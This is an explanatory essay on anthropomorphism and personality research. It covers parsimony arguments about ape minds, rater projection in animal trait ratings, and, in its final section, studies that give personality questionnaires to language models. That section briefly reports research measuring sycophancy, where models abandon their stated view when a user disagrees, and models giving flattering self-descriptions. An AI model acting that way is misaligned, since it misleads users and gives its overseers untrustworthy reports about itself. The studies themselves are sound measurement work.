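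Raising a probability may not raise it very far. Suppose that, before considering humans, we thought there was a 10 percent chance that chimpanzees had some trait. Suppose also that humans would have a 60 percent chance of having it if chimpanzees did, and a 20 percent chance if chimpanzees didn't. Once we learn that humans have it, the probability for chimpanzees becomes

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25

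So the human case more than doubles the probability, but chimpanzees still probably lack the trait.

Sober's analysis also shows when close relatives are the better guide. He gives each branch of the tree a number for how strongly species at its end resemble the ancestor at its start. He then multiplies the numbers along the path between two species to get the correlation between them. If the human and chimpanzee branches are both 0.9, the correlation between the two species is 0.81. The longer path from humans to orangutans has three branches. If these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81, the correlation is only about 0.66, as de Waal would expect.

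But this assumes that all the lineages change at the same rate. If the human lineage changed much faster, so that its number is 0.5, the correlation between humans and chimpanzees falls to 0.45, while the one between chimpanzees and orangutans is still 0.66. Chimpanzees would then tell us more about orangutans than about people, although they are more closely related to people. (With computers there is no path to follow at all, and Sober thinks that extrapolating from ourselves to them is arguably unjustified.)

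### Povinelli's objection

Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist who spent many years testing chimpanzees, thinks the human lineage did change much faster than the chimpanzee lineage. Povinelli (2004), in *Of apes & men*, points out that since the split, the human pelvis, knee and foot have changed shape, the brain has tripled in size and humans have acquired language, while chimpanzees have probably changed relatively little. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, add that some bats navigate by echolocation although their closest living relatives don't, and no biologist considers this a crisis for evolutionary theory.

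Povinelli takes it for granted that chimpanzees have mental states, so he isn't a behaviorist. He also accepts that they form concepts of things they can observe, such as faces, threats and fruit trees, but he doubts that they have concepts of things nobody can observe, such as another animal's beliefs. On his account, the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was already good at predicting what others would do from their posture, gaze and past behavior. Humans kept this ability and gained the ability to explain the same behavior by what others see, want and believe.

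If he is right, we should expect humans and chimpanzees to behave alike most of the time, because both still rely on the older system. Everyday resemblance is therefore no evidence against him. Counting evolutionary changes does not help de Waal either, because the ability to reason about minds evolved once in both cases, before the split if chimpanzees have it and after the split if only humans do. Sober reaches the same result and says that parsimony should leave us agnostic unless chimpanzees do something that requires the extra ability.

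Povinelli and his colleagues tested whether chimpanzees understand that others can see by letting them beg for food from either of two caretakers, one with a blindfold over her eyes and one with a blindfold over her mouth. Two-year-old children gestured to the one who could see them, but the chimpanzees showed no preference. After enough trials they learned to choose correctly, and further tests suggested that they were relying on visible cues, such as whether they could see a face. They did know from the start to beg from someone facing them rather than someone facing away.

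Other researchers got more encouraging results by making chimpanzees compete for food. A low-ranking chimpanzee that could see two pieces of food tended to go for the one that a barrier hid from a dominant rival. Povinelli replies that the chimpanzee could simply have learned to avoid food in the open when a dominant animal is about to come in.

Povinelli and Vonk suggest a test that would rule out this kind of reply. A chimpanzee puts two buckets of different colors over its head and finds that it can see through only one. Then, for the first time, it meets two people wearing the buckets. If it begs from the person who can see, it can't be relying on anything it learned from watching people in buckets, so it must be using its own experience to work out theirs. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, is less hopeful about experiments. He argues that an animal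 can reason about minds only if it can already reason about behavior, and that reasoning about behavior is enough to explain all the results so far.

That is a reason to withhold judgment about whether chimpanzees think about minds, not to conclude that they don't. Sober distinguishes between these two uses of simplicity. Povinelli also may not treat children and chimpanzees alike. He thinks the two-year-olds probably understood who could see them, but they too might have learned that people with covered eyes don't respond. Older children and adults provide further evidence because they can tell us what they think somebody else sees.

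The objection undermines de Waal's suggestion that Georgia knew what he knew. It matters less for his claim about Binti Jua, because the sight of the fallen boy could have moved her even if she had no concept of what he felt. Povinelli says that chimpanzees regularly deceive each other, but without trying to change what anyone believes. A keeper who rates a chimpanzee as "deceptive" to summarize its behavior can agree with him. The objection has even less force against ratings of "irritable" and "playful", because an animal can be either without thinking about minds.

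### False attribution and false denial

Researchers who ask whether an animal has some characteristic can wrongly conclude that it does (false attribution, a type-1 error) or that it doesn't (false denial, a type-2 error). Psychology students learn that type-1 errors are worse. Morgan's canon reduces the risk of false attribution, but Sober says this isn't enough to justify it, because a rule in favor of anthropomorphism would reduce the risk of false denial. In a passage that Andrews quotes, Sober proposes that we adopt neither as a default and wait for observations that discriminate between them.

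Andrews and Huss think that the usual preference for type-2 errors is confused. Textbooks often define a type-2 error as failing to reject the starting hypothesis when it is false. A researcher who makes this error has only missed a discovery, for example by reporting that a study found no good evidence of sympathy in gorillas. But saying that gorillas have no sympathy is a positive claim, and if it is wrong, it is just as false as wrongly claiming that they do. Andrews and Huss accuse skeptics of moving from reporting no good evidence of a trait to claiming that animals lack it. As an example, they quote a 2008 paper co-written by Povinelli on the human ability to reinterpret the world in symbolic terms, which concludes that nonhuman animals "didn't (and still don't) get it".

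Some writers also question why the starting hypothesis should be that animals lack a given psychological ability. One textbook advises students to choose the most boring outcome as their starting hypothesis, but people disagree about which outcome that is. Some would be amazed if apes could reason about minds, and others would be amazed if our closest relatives had none of our psychological abilities.

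Andrews, writing alone, agrees with Sober's analysis but still considers anthropodenial the worst error, because it holds back science. Researchers who never risk a false claim will make fewer true ones, and those who assume that an animal lacks an ability may never design an experiment to look for it. Barker and Povinelli have the opposite worry, arguing in *Anthropomorphomania and the Rise of the Animal Mind* (2019) that anthropomorphism has hindered research into how humans and animals are alike and how they differ.

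Both describe a real danger, and in both cases the harm comes from treating an open question as settled. People can do this by confidently answering "yes" as well as "no", as the Yerkes staff did when they went on believing that Pati attacked by stealth and Bimba didn't. Andrews makes a good case for investigating humanlike abilities, but Sober's rule is better for deciding what to believe about them.

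Decisions about how to treat an animal are different, because the two errors have different consequences. A keeper about to reach through the mesh should worry more about wrongly believing that a chimpanzee is friendly, while a vet considering painkillers should worry more about wrongly believing that an animal isn't in pain.

### Ape personality

Shared ancestry gives us some reason to expect ape personality to resemble ours, so a humanlike dimension in chimpanzees isn't suspicious in itself. But we can't infer from shared ancestry which dimensions the species will have in common. King and Figueredo found versions of all five human dimensions in chimpanzees, along with dominance, while in ratings of orangutans, openness and conscientiousness formed a single dimension.

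If these results are correct, the common ancestor of all three species could have had a single combined dimension that split in two before humans and chimpanzees separated, or two dimensions that merged in the orangutan lineage. Each history requires one change, so counting changes doesn't show which is more likely. Researchers would need to look at a more distant relative, such as a monkey. If monkeys also had the combined dimension, it probably came first, because otherwise the two dimensions would have had to merge twice.

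Whether orangutans have conscientiousness may therefore be a bad question, because a yes or no answer overlooks either how their version of the trait differs from ours or how much the two have in common. It's more informative to report which behaviors go together in each species.

De Waal's definition also covers blindness to what is animal-like in ourselves, and dominance may be an example. It is a separate personality dimension in chimpanzees but not in the Big Five. If other apes also have this dimension, the simplest explanation is that our common ancestor had it and it changed in the human lineage. Or people may still have it, but questionnaires designed for people may divide it among other dimensions.

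But a count is only as reliable as its data, and even the results for chimpanzees conflict. King and Figueredo found a dimension like human neuroticism, but no such dimension appeared among the chimpanzees at Bastrop. The difference might come from the animals, the questionnaires or the statistical choices.

Sober points out that any shared influence can make two species alike, not just a common ancestor. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, but people also fill in the personality rating forms for both, which could also make their ratings similar.

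## Do trait ratings describe the animal or the rater?

According to the projection hypothesis, the humanlike dimensions found in animal trait ratings come from the raters. In the version that matters most for factor analysis, raters fill gaps in what they have seen using an implicit personality theory, their beliefs about which traits go together. A keeper who often sees a chimpanzee poking at new objects, but has rarely noticed it playing, may still rate it as playful because the keeper believes curious individuals are usually playful.

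This claim is about correlations between traits, so it doesn't imply that keepers know nothing about their animals. They could be right about which chimpanzee is the most curious and still be wrong to think it is also playful.

The rival view is that the dimensions reflect how behaviors correlate in the animals themselves. Both views predict that keepers will agree with each other, and both can explain humanlike dimensions, so neither finding helps us choose between them. But if the link between curiosity and playfulness exists only in the keepers' minds, an observer who records exploring and playing separately should find them unrelated, and people should produce much the same dimensions for almost any species, including animals they have barely met. If the link is in the animals, the recorded behaviors should correlate, and the dimensions should differ between species that behave differently.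 Both views could also be partly right, with keepers' beliefs exaggerating a real link.

Raters can distort their scores in other ways. A nervous keeper may see nervousness in every animal, and one who thinks males are bold may rate every male as bold. A study that rules out one of these errors may not detect the others.

### A correlation made by the raters

Suppose that four monkeys deserve scores of 2, 3, 5 and 6 for curiosity, and 5, 2, 6 and 3 for playfulness. Both sets of scores average 4. To find the correlation, we subtract 4 from every score, multiply each monkey's two differences together and add up the results:

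(−2 × 1) + (−1 × −2) + (1 × 2) + (2 × −1) = 0

The correlation is therefore zero. Now suppose that two people rate all four monkeys. One is generous and adds 1 to every score, while the other is harsh and subtracts 1. If we pool their eight pairs of scores, the products add up to 8, and the squared differences add up to 28 for each trait, so

correlation = 8 / 28 ≈ 0.29

The monkeys are the same, but a correlation appears because one rater gave high scores for both traits and the other gave low scores for both. It returns to zero if we subtract each rater's average from their scores. The average is 5 for the generous rater and 3 for the harsh one.

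Averaging the two raters' scores for each monkey would also work here, but only because both people rated every monkey. In studies that combine several zoos, different people rate different animals. In *Observations versus assessments of personality*, Uher and Visalberghi (2016) collected ratings of 150 capuchin monkeys at nine institutions and found that average scores differed significantly between institutions on 37 of 52 items. They put each institution's scores on a common scale before running a factor analysis. This removes the effect of a generous group of raters, but also any real difference between one institution's monkeys and another's.

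A belief that all the raters share is much harder to remove. Suppose that both raters think curious monkeys are playful, and that each gives a playfulness score halfway between the one the monkey deserves and its curiosity score. (Most forms allow only whole numbers, but that doesn't affect the point.)

| Monkey | Curiosity | Playfulness it deserves | Playfulness the raters give |
|---|---|---|---|
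| A | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Curiosity and rated playfulness now correlate at 5/√(10 × 5), or about 0.71. Subtracting each rater's average makes no difference, because the belief lowered some monkeys' scores and raised others'. More raters won't help if they hold the same belief. They will agree with each other, and the researcher will conclude that the ratings are reliable.

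Even a comparison with behavior can miss the problem. If an observer recorded how much each monkey played and got exactly the scores in the third column, the raters' playfulness scores would also correlate with the observer's at about 0.71, a result most researchers would be very pleased with. To detect the raters' belief, the observer would also have to record curiosity and notice that the two behaviors were unrelated even though the two ratings were correlated.

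### Taking the raters out

In 2012, Weiss and colleagues tested the charge of projection in *All too human?*, a study of chimpanzees and orangutans. Raters scored the apes from 1 to 7 on 40 or 50 items, and the researchers used statistical methods to remove the raters' biases. The chimpanzees still appeared to have all five human personality dimensions, and the orangutans three. The researchers concluded that these personalities were not anthropomorphic projections.

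The example of the generous and harsh raters shows how such corrections work. Subtracting each rater's average leaves the differences between monkeys, and the correlation disappears. Subtracting each monkey's average instead leaves the differences between raters. One rater's scores all become +1 and the other's all become −1 on both traits, so the correlation is exactly 1. A multilevel analysis can estimate the correlations at the rater and animal levels together. If a dimension comes from the raters' individual habits, it should appear in the differences between raters and weaken in the differences between animals.

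Humanlike dimensions remain after correction, which is good evidence that they don't come from some raters being more generous than others or from similar personal quirks. But they could still come from a belief that all the raters share. If every rater scores a curious monkey as more playful than it is, the error becomes part of that monkey's average. Correcting for differences between raters doesn't remove the error. Removing the differences between monkeys does, but it also removes the real differences, so neither method can separate what a monkey is like from what all the raters assume about it.

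The difference between the two species is more helpful, because it suggests that raters weren't applying one human pattern to every ape. The chimpanzee dimension of dominance doesn't fit the human pattern very well either. *Dominance in Human Personality Space and in Hominoid Phylogeny* notes that fearful animals tend to score low on dominance in several primate species, with exceptions. In the human scheme, fearfulness is mainly a sign of neuroticism. But raters can have different beliefs about different species. Someone who thinks of orangutans as quiet loners, or assumes that the boss of a chimpanzee group is fearless, could produce these results without drawing on the Big Five.

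Weiss also cites genetic evidence. An analysis of 145 zoo chimpanzees found considerable evidence that dominance was heritable, and none of the variation in personality seemed to come from living in the same zoo. In a later analysis of 128 chimpanzees, genetic effects accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in dominance. It is hard to see how keepers could produce these results by projecting, unless they knew which animals were related and expected relatives to be alike.

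However, Weiss found that only the dominance dimension was heritable in the first analysis. A heritable score also doesn't prove that researchers have grouped the traits correctly. In the example of the shared belief, half of each playfulness score is curiosity. If curiosity ran in monkey families, rated playfulness would seem to run in families too, even if playing did not.

Comparing ratings from different places helps rule out the shared local stories that Andrews discussed. Weiss and two colleagues compared ratings of 74 zoo chimpanzees with ratings of 43 at a sanctuary in the Republic of the Congo. Dominance, extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness appeared in both groups. Neuroticism and openness were not clearly the same, which Weiss attributes to the questionnaire having only three items for one and two for the other. Local stories can't explain the four dimensions that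 matched, but beliefs shared by people in both places could.

### Projection onto dogs and onto people

Researchers can test whether people project their own traits onto animals by asking them to rate both themselves and the animals. If anxious people tend to rate dogs as anxious, they may be projecting. But even a strong tendency would be hard to interpret without comparing it with how they rate other people, because people may project their traits onto each other too.

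*Anthropomorphism as a special case of social perception* (Kwan, Gosling and John, 2008) reports two studies comparing how people perceive dogs and humans. The studies used the social relations model, which splits a judgment into a part that comes from the person judging, a part that comes from the individual being judged, and a part particular to that pair. People projected their views of themselves and of others no more strongly onto dogs than onto other humans.

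This is a serious problem for anyone who rejects ratings of animals but accepts ratings of people. But it doesn't show that projection onto dogs is small, because projection onto people might be large. It also concerns a different error from the one in the monkey example. People can believe that curious dogs are playful without being curious or playful themselves, so comparing their ratings of dogs with their ratings of themselves wouldn't reveal that belief.

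Kwan and colleagues also found that stereotypes about dogs' appearance affected people's judgments of them. Scientific American's *Don't Judge a Dog By Its Coat* discusses research on how a dog's coat color and ear shape influence the personality people see in it. Samuel Gosling, one of Kwan's co-authors and a leading defender of animal personality research, accepts this limitation. In *Does Your Dog Have a Unique Personality?*, on the pet website Kinship, he says that questionnaires don't rule out ratings based on a stereotype such as "bigger animals are more aggressive".

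A stereotype like this can make people agree about a dog they have never met. Researchers can check for it by asking strangers to rate the dogs from photographs alone. If the owners' ratings predict the dogs' behavior no better than the strangers' ratings do, knowing the dogs for years has not made the owners' ratings more accurate.

In *A Dog's Got Personality* (2003), Gosling, Kwan and John compared owners' descriptions of their dogs with the judgments of strangers who had watched the dogs in a series of tests. The descriptions matched the strangers' judgments about as well as similar descriptions of people did, so the owners must have known something about their dogs that another person could see. But the strangers were also making judgments, and they may have shared some of the owners' beliefs about dogs. Counting or timing particular acts would have left less room for those beliefs.

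### Twenty apes in Leipzig

Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, counted and timed the behaviour of 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo, five each of bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Jana Uher had drawn the possible traits from the biological literature on these species rather than starting from human trait words. She listed what apes generally do and the situations in which they do it, then combined the two lists. For example, an ape that investigates an unfamiliar object may be curious, and one that screams and flees may be anxious. The method also produced traits that the Big Five hardly covers, such as food orientation and sexual activity.

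The researchers gave the apes 14 tests. In one, an experimenter wearing a mask came in silently and offered food with gloved hands, poking the stiffened fingers of one glove through the mesh. In another, the researchers gave the apes ordinary apple slices and strangely colored food, and some apes threw the colored pieces straight out of the cage. The researchers also watched the apes in their social groups. They analyzed more than 120 hours of video and spent another 240 hours observing the apes directly.

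Ten keepers rated the apes. Except for a few who helped with particular tests, the keepers were not present while the researchers recorded behavior. Some rating items were adjectives, such as "very curious", and others described behavior, such as often touching new objects for a long time.

Across 17 traits, ratings on adjectives and ratings on descriptions of behavior had an average correlation of 0.71. The descriptions correlated with the recorded behavior at 0.56, the adjectives at only 0.35. Part of the gap may be because the adjectives are broader. A keeper who calls an ape curious may be thinking of dozens of situations, and the researchers tested two. But Uher and Asendorpf point to research on people in which descriptions of behavior were better examples of a trait than adjectives of the same breadth.

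The average combines adjectives with very different correlations. Ratings of dominance, physical activity and curiosity correlated with behavior at 0.55 to 0.61. But apes that keepers rated as friendly to other apes did not groom or sit in contact with them more than apes rated less friendly did, so the word must have meant something else to the keepers. Similarly, "excitable" apes tended to react more strongly to strange events, such as the masked visitor, but not to the approach of feeding time, although the form contained no instruction to think about one rather than the other.

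The usual remedy is to print a definition next to each adjective. Weiss thinks this is important because it leaves raters less freedom to decide what a word means. Uher and Asendorpf are skeptical. They cite a widely used list that defines "gentle" as responding to others "in an easy, kind manner", which only replaces one human word with two more. King's definition of "fearful" is better in this respect because it mentions screaming and running away, which an observer can count.

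Uher and Asendorpf still reject the idea that ratings merely reflect the raters' theories. They found that keepers agreed more about traits that were easier to observe at the center. In the first round of ratings, agreement correlated with ease of observation at 0.63 for the adjectives and 0.67 for the descriptions. If the keepers had agreed only because they shared beliefs or talked to each other, their agreement shouldn't have depended on how visible a trait was.

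That is persuasive evidence that the keepers based their ratings on what they saw. But it applies to one trait at a time, and people can observe curiosity carefully while still assuming too much about how it relates to playfulness. With so few apes, the researchers couldn't use factor analysis to find out which traits went together.

### Capuchins in Rome

The study of 150 capuchins repeated the comparison on a larger scale, but it compared ratings with behavior in far fewer than 150 monkeys. Forty-nine people rated the 150 monkeys, but the 146 behavioral measures came only from monkeys at a primate center in Rome, where 13 people provided the ratings. Uher, Addessi and Visalberghi (2013), in *Contextualised behavioural measurements of personality differences obtained in behavioural tests*, describe the same kind of measurements in 26 adult capuchins, and the later comparisons between ratings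 and behavior involve between 15 and 26 monkeys. The detail of the recordings makes up for the small sample, since each monkey that completed everything was recorded for about 31 hours over 60 days.

The results were similar to those from Leipzig, except that descriptions of behavior did no better than adjectives. The two kinds of rating correlated with each other at 0.73 on average, but with recorded behavior at only 0.38 and 0.39. The correlations again varied widely between traits. Monkeys that people rated as aggressive toward other monkeys did behave more aggressively, with a correlation of 0.81 for the adjective. For competitiveness, the two kinds of rating correlated with each other at 0.90, but neither was related to the monkeys' recorded behavior. The raters clearly had a consistent idea of which monkeys were competitive, but the correlations can't show whether that idea was wrong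 or the tests measured some other kind of competition.

A defender of ratings can fairly object that 0.38 looks worse than it is. Neither method is perfectly reliable, and this limits how closely the two can agree. In Rome, the raters' average scores had a reliability of about 0.66. Most of the behavioral scores had a reliability of about 0.66 too, which rises to about 0.80 when we average the two rounds of recording. Even if both methods measured exactly the same thing, we should expect a correlation of only

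√(0.66 × 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The ratings reached a little over half of what was possible, so they leave a lot unexplained, but they are far from pure invention.

The evidence on sex differences is more worrying. Uher and Visalberghi found that raters scored males and females differently on 12 of 20 traits, describing males as more curious, competitive and persistent, for example. In the recorded behavior, the sexes differed only in dominance and in aggression toward other monkeys. Raters also scored males as much less anxious than females, by about 1.3 standard deviations, although the recorded behavior suggested that males were, if anything, slightly more anxious. They also missed an age difference, since younger monkeys behaved far more impulsively than older ones but weren't rated as more impulsive.

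Uher and Visalberghi think the raters were applying stereotypes about men and women to monkeys. Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal this if they shared the stereotypes. The comparison included only 11 males and 16 females, so the tests could easily have missed modest differences in behavior, though probably not ones as large as the raters described. The raters might also have seen males being bold in situations that the tests didn't include. An experiment could test for stereotyping by showing people a film of one monkey and telling half of them it is male and half that it is female. Because both groups would see the same behavior, any difference between their ratings couldn't come from the monkey.

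The researchers also asked six of the raters to explain what the items meant to them. One item described a monkey that arrives quickly when there is food. It was meant to measure interest in food, but the raters associated it with monkeys that were "dominant", "gluttonous", "reactive" or had "no fear". Another described a monkey that jumps at the grate when somebody stands there and may try to grab the person. Some raters thought such a monkey might feel threatened, and others thought it was bold. Only about 54 percent of the raters' words and phrases fitted the trait the researchers had in mind, or about 60 percent if closely related traits count as matches.

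This probably exaggerates how badly people misread the form. For items that described behavior, the researchers had asked what type of individual would do such a thing, which encourages people to go beyond the behavior. But the answers still reveal parts of people's implicit personality theories, such as the belief that a monkey that gets to food quickly is dominant. That belief may be correct, since dominant monkeys might well get to food first. It becomes a problem if a rater uses speed at feeding time as evidence of dominance in monkeys that never challenge others.

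The monkeys also seemed more consistent in the ratings than in the tests. When the researchers repeated everything a few weeks later, single rating items correlated on average at 0.74 to 0.77 with the earlier scores, compared with 0.60 for single behavioral measures. Uher and Visalberghi think the raters overestimated the monkeys' consistency. They may be right, because people who have made up their minds about a monkey may ignore its recent behavior. But a rating also draws on years of acquaintance, and averaging many occasions makes a score more stable even when the rater is unbiased.

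A factor analysis of the ratings produced five dimensions, including one that combined curiosity, inventiveness and persistence, and another that combined playfulness, activity and impulsiveness. The evidence so far doesn't quite show whether those traits go together in capuchins or only in people's minds. To find out, the researchers would have had to run the same analysis on the recorded behavior, but they decided they had too few monkeys.

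They do cite earlier research, including a study of 104 crab-eating macaques with 99 raters, in which behavior had a more complicated and less coherent structure than ratings. The projection hypothesis predicts this, because beliefs about personality are tidier than behavior. But random variation in behavior has the same effect, because it weakens the correlations between recorded acts and makes their structure look messier, even if the animals have simple personalities.

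A rating expresses a memory and an opinion, but it is still useful for studying behavior if it rises and falls with that behavior. Uher and Visalberghi therefore go too far when they conclude that researchers cannot use ratings to study behavior at all. In Rome, ratings of aggression tracked the animals' behavior but ratings of competitiveness did not, so each trait has to be tested separately.

### Which claims need recorded behavior

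Defenders of ratings prefer them for practical reasons. A few keepers can describe a whole colony in an afternoon, and they remember fights and friendships that a visiting researcher would miss. Uher (2008), in *Three Methodological Core Issues of Comparative Personality Research*, agrees that people are good at combining many observations into one judgment. But she argues that ratings save time largely because other researchers do the slow work of checking them, and that hardly anyone had done this work in animal research.

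Uher was replying partly to Weiss and his colleague Mark Adams, who objected that behavioral tests give researchers no common scale for comparing species. To measure boldness, for example, researchers have touched squid with an eyedropper and lifted hermit crabs out of the water and turned them upside down. These procedures have almost nothing in common, whereas a questionnaire can use the same word for every species. Uher answers that the procedures have the same purpose, which is to measure how an animal recovers from a fright. Using the same word also doesn't guarantee the same meaning, as the keepers in Leipzig showed with "friendly".

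The choice of words also affects how many dimensions researchers find. A list of adjectives originally drawn up for rhesus monkeys produced three dimensions in chimpanzees, while King's list repeatedly produced six. The difference presumably comes from the lists, because factor analysis can group only the traits on the form, and King took most of his from the human Big Five.

On their own, ratings can show that people who know a group of animals see lasting differences between them and agree about which animals have which traits. This can be enough for a zoo that wants to know which animals to watch when it introduces a newcomer. Ratings are also a good source of hypotheses. If 13 people independently think that one capuchin is unusually competitive, what they have noticed is worth investigating.

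Researchers need recorded behavior before they can claim that a trait word means what they intended, or that males really are more curious than females. High agreement between raters is no substitute for it. *Interrater Reliability in Nonhuman Personality* (Pritchard, 2025) reviews agreement between raters across many species, which is useful for deciding how many raters a study needs.

The claim that animals have humanlike personality dimensions needs even more evidence, because it is about which traits go together. Researchers would have to record the behaviors behind each trait separately, in enough animals for a factor analysis, and see whether the behaviors form the same groups as the ratings. They could also ask people who have never met the animals which traits they expect to go together. If the keepers' ratings matched these expectations more closely than they matched the recorded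 behavior, the dimensions would probably come from the raters.

Recording 150 capuchins as thoroughly as the ones in Rome would take about 4,700 hours, which helps explain why researchers usually ask keepers to rate the animals instead.

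## Applying the arguments against attribution to language models

Recording a capuchin's behavior takes weeks, but recording a language model's takes minutes, so researchers could study models without questionnaires. Most use them anyway, giving the model a form written for people, such as the Big Five Inventory, to fill in about itself. This removes the keeper, whose beliefs were the main worry in animal research, but the model's answers still reflect such beliefs.

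### Projection without a keeper

When keepers wrongly assume that curious animals are playful, the mistake is entirely the keepers', because animals don't understand trait words. A language model, however, has learned from human writing which traits people think go together, and it can reproduce those beliefs when it answers questions about itself. Its scores may then have a humanlike structure that its behavior lacks, even though no human rated it.

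Correcting for differences between raters, as Weiss did for apes, can't show whether a model's answers reflect its own traits or a learned belief about which traits go together, because the model is the only respondent. A researcher who gives it the questionnaire 30 times will get answers shaped by the same belief each time. Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either, since all of them learned from people's writing.

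*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) examined at what stage of training a humanlike structure appears by comparing two versions of six small models, a base version trained only to predict text and one trained further as an assistant. Each version answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation (self-control and goal-directed behavior) 27 times, under slightly different settings. In the assistant versions, self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness, agreeableness, openness and extraversion and fell with neuroticism, mostly as they do in people. In the base versions, the links with conscientiousness and agreeableness were only about 60 percent as strong, and the links with the other three traits were unreliable.

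This is a problem for the simplest form of the projection argument. The base versions had also learned from human writing, so if that were enough to produce the structure, they should have shown it too. They may have been too erratic at filling in forms for it to show. But the further training may also have added something. It raised openness by about 1.5 standard deviations and agreeableness by 0.5, and lowered neuroticism by about 1, all of which make a respondent sound nicer.

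A tendency to give flattering answers can by itself produce humanlike correlations between traits. If three models differed only in the strength of this tendency, they might score 3, 4 and 5 on conscientiousness and 3, 2 and 1 on neuroticism, a correlation of exactly −1.

Models don't always produce a humanlike structure, though. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, cites studies in which the human dimensions did not appear. Contreras also wrote 300 new items about behaviors characteristic of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Factor analysis of the answers produced five dimensions, none of which clearly matched a Big Five trait: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. So the choice of items matters for models,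 as it did for chimpanzees, and training on human text doesn't make every set of answers fit a human pattern.

Researchers could test the projection argument on a small model by rewriting its training text so that curious characters are usually lazy. If the model then linked curiosity with laziness on the questionnaire but not in its behavior, the link would have come from what people write about traits. Researchers could not run this test on a keeper, because they cannot change what a keeper has learned from.

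### Explaining an agreeable score

If a model scores 4.6 out of 5 on agreeableness, it may have a general disposition to be considerate, but under Morgan's canon we should first check whether something simpler could produce the score.

The model might be imitating typical answers. People who fill in personality forms mostly describe themselves as kind, so "agree" is a likely continuation of "I am considerate to almost everyone". Researchers could test this by putting the form at the end of a document in which ten earlier respondents have all described themselves as surly. If the model is imitating typical answers, its score for kindness should fall sharply. Researchers could also ask about habits for which human writing offers no typical answer, as Contreras did with the disclaimers.

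A language model might also prefer answers that sound desirable. Han and colleagues cite studies in which models scored unusually high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Researchers can test for this preference with items that make agreeableness sound bad, such as "I give way to people even when they are wrong". If a model endorses the flattering items but rejects this one, its score reflects a preference for flattering descriptions. Researchers could also make the model choose between two equally attractive descriptions, such as "kind" and "honest".

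A model's score may also depend on how the items are worded. Some models tend to agree with any statement, so they will score high on a form that contains only statements like "I am considerate". The usual safeguard is to include reversed items, for which agreement lowers the score. On a five-point scale, a model that answers 4 to both "I am considerate" and "I am often rude" gets 4 for the first and 6 − 4 = 2 for the second, for an average of 3. Paraphrasing the items is another good check. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores varied more than people's when a questionnaire was repeated, and that rewording the items made the models' answers inconsistent.

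Contreras found an even larger effect of format. The 300 items included direct statements and short scenarios with four possible responses, and both covered the same tendencies. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. At least one format must therefore have failed to measure the intended tendencies.

If the model has a general disposition to be considerate, it should also be considerate in conversations that have nothing to do with personality, such as when it corrects a mistake, turns down a request or haggles over a price. Researchers would need to record such conversations for many models and check whether the high scorers are more considerate than the low scorers. That result would be evidence of a disposition even if the models had learned to be considerate by imitation, just as a monkey that has learned to be bold is still bold.

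Morgan's canon doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. Morgan ranked mental processes by the order in which they evolved, and language models didn't evolve. Ranking the processes by sophistication is no easier, because playing a considerate person throughout a long argument without a slip may well take more sophistication than a simple tendency to choose mild words.

The argument that Clatterbuck and Sober found in Morgan also applies to language models, with training in place of natural selection. If developers rewarded a model only for its answers to personality questionnaires, we would have no reason to expect training to improve anything else. But developers mostly score replies to ordinary requests, and the people who judge those replies probably prefer considerate ones. We can therefore reasonably expect training to produce a general tendency to be considerate, though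 this still needs testing.

### "It only predicts text"

The claim that a language model only predicts text is compatible with its having traits, although some critics would use it to dismiss all of these explanations. It describes the model at another level and doesn't lead us to expect different behavior than "the model is agreeable" does, so it isn't a rival explanation. A polite assistant and an abusive one both produce their replies by computing likely next words, so that fact can't explain why one of them is polite. In the same way, nerve cells produce the behavior of both a placid chimpanzee and an irritable one.

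It is also a little out of date for assistants, because the replies that score well in their further training aren't always the ones a person would be most likely to write.

Still, knowing how a model works can suggest real rival explanations for its behavior. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) describes work by McCoy and colleagues, who looked for weaknesses that learning to predict text should cause. They found that models' failures depend on how probable a task or an example is, even in a model designed for reasoning. Someone who thought of the model as a person taking an exam would be unlikely to look for this pattern.

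The same approach could show that a trait word is too broad. If a model is polite in English emails but rude in a rare language or an odd file format, "polite" mainly describes how it handles familiar material. Timberlake did something similar when he asked what a maze is like for an animal with whiskers.

### Self-report against behavior

Han and colleagues went on to compare questionnaire scores with behavior in 12 assistant models. The largest included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers adapted several tasks from human psychology:

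- In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would cost it points.
- In a word-association task, it paired names from different social groups with good or bad words.
- It answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice, which gave one measure of whether its confidence was justified and another of whether it was consistent.
- It gave its view on a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. If it switched sides, that counted as sycophancy.

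Research on people suggests how each trait should affect behavior on each task. More agreeable models, for example, should give in to the user more often. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant in the models, and 52 percent of those matched the expected direction, compared with 50 percent by chance. Large models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, 64 percent matched for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, but only the last figure was clearly above chance. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on their sycophancy.

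This is good evidence that a model's answers on a Big Five questionnaire poorly predict its behavior, but weaker evidence that models have no traits. Models might have stable tendencies that combine differently from ours, and a test for the direction found in humans would miss them. Broad traits are also poor predictors of how people behave on single tasks.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) took up this last problem. They note that people's traits rarely correlate with specific behaviors above about 0.20, whereas people's intentions about a specific behavior correlate with it at about 0.47. So they also asked 11 models narrower questions, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game.

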